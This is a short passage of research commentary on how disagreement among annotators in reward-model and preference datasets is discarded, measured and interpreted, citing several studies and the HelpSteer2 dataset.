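Some annotator disagreement is discarded before training starts. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree. That is easier to defend for a benchmark like this one, which gives annotators explicit criteria, than for a general question about which answer is better. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies majority labels on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, and reports that they make classifiers overconfident where people disagree. The paper only hypothesizes that reward models behave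 the same way, and it concedes that a two-to-one split may just mean that one person misread the post.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on dataset makers to publish each annotator's judgements, as the HelpSteer2 dataset now does. This would show how common disagreement is, but a 70/30 split among different people could still reflect either accidental clicks or real differences in preference. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two, because they should usually repeat a real preference but rarely an accidental click.
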